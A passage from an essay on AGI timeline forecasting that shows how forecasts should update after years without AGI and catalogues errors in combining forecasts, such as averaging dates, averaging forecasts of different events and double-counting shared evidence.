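| Years without AGI | Weight on the fast view | Chance of AGI in the next year | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 31% |
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 27% | 7% | 50% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% | 67% |

One quiet year is weak evidence against the fast view, because a quiet year has an 80% chance even if that view is right. Five quiet years raise the chance of no AGI by 2050 from 31% to 50%. Four of those points come from having fewer years left, which would raise the chance to 35% even if the weights stayed at 50% each. The other 15 points come from lowering the weight on the fast view.

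"Quiet" here means only that AGI has not arrived. If AI systems improve during those five years in a way that is three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, the weight on the fast view ends at 52%, slightly higher than it started. People who gave early dates in 2023 are in roughly this position, because AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected.

Forecasts on Metaculus also move this way. Metaculus' *Will the world remain "normal" through 2030, according to specified criteria?* (2024), which resolves at the start of 2030, rose from 50% in December 2024 to 70% in November 2025. If the yearly chance of something abnormal had stayed at about 13%, the forecast would have risen only to about 57% over those eleven months, so the forecasters must also have lowered that yearly chance, to about 8%.

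The same reasoning applies to *S* once AGI exists. If AGI arrived in 2030 and growth was still 3% in 2040, forecasters should put more weight on the possibility that some bottleneck is permanent.

### Errors in combining forecasts

People often average dates, which gives strange results even when every date refers to the same event. Constant hazards of 10% and 1% a year give median dates of 2033 and 2095, which average 2064. Averaging the probabilities for each year instead, with equal weight on each hazard, gives a median of 2044. A few very late dates can make an average decades later, even though they are weak evidence about how likely AGI is in the next 20 years.

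Averaging forecasts of different events doesn't give the probability of any of them. Hadshar lists forecasts for 2050 made between 2020 and early 2023, including about 21% from superforecasters for AGI, 46% for a project being able to afford the training compute in Cotra's model, 50% for Cotra's transformative AI, and 63% from Samotsvety for AGI. These four average 45%, but two of them come from the same Cotra report, so the average also counts her work twice.

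Counting shared evidence twice is harder to notice when different people publish it. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He also has his own reasons, but his forecast and theirs are not independent evidence for early AGI. The AI Futures Project in turn relies heavily on METR's measurements. If you start at 50% and one piece of evidence is three times as likely if AGI is near, your probability should rise to 75%. If you read about that evidence in three places and treat each report as new, it will rise to 96%.

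Another mistake is to average each input separately and then combine the averages. For the fast, middle and slow cases with equal weights, the average *N* is 48% and the average *S* is 40%, which together give 69% instead of the correct 65%. The case with the earliest AGI also has the quickest transformation, and averaging the inputs separately loses that correlation. The ten-step argument of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is open to a similar objection, and with ten inputs the error can be much larger.

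People's own estimates don't always fit together either. Karger and colleagues used economists' overall forecasts and their forecasts for rapid AI progress to work out what the economists must expect in the other scenarios. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the answers were impossible to reconcile, usually because the economist's overall range was too narrow to include the wide range they had given for rapid progress. Some of these failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers. Still, anyone who has given a probability for AGI, another for its effects and a third for the status quo should check that the three satisfy the formula.

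A model's range of dates also leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong. The error range on von Foerster's doomsday date, for example, didn't include the possibility that families would choose to have fewer children. Running a model thousands of times with different inputs doesn't fix this if every run makes the same assumption about how progress works. Forecasters can account for it by giving some weight to a separate forecast for the case where the model is wrong. Alexander does this informally, attributing his 25% chance of AGI after 2045 partly to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly to the fact that some smart people think such late dates are possible.
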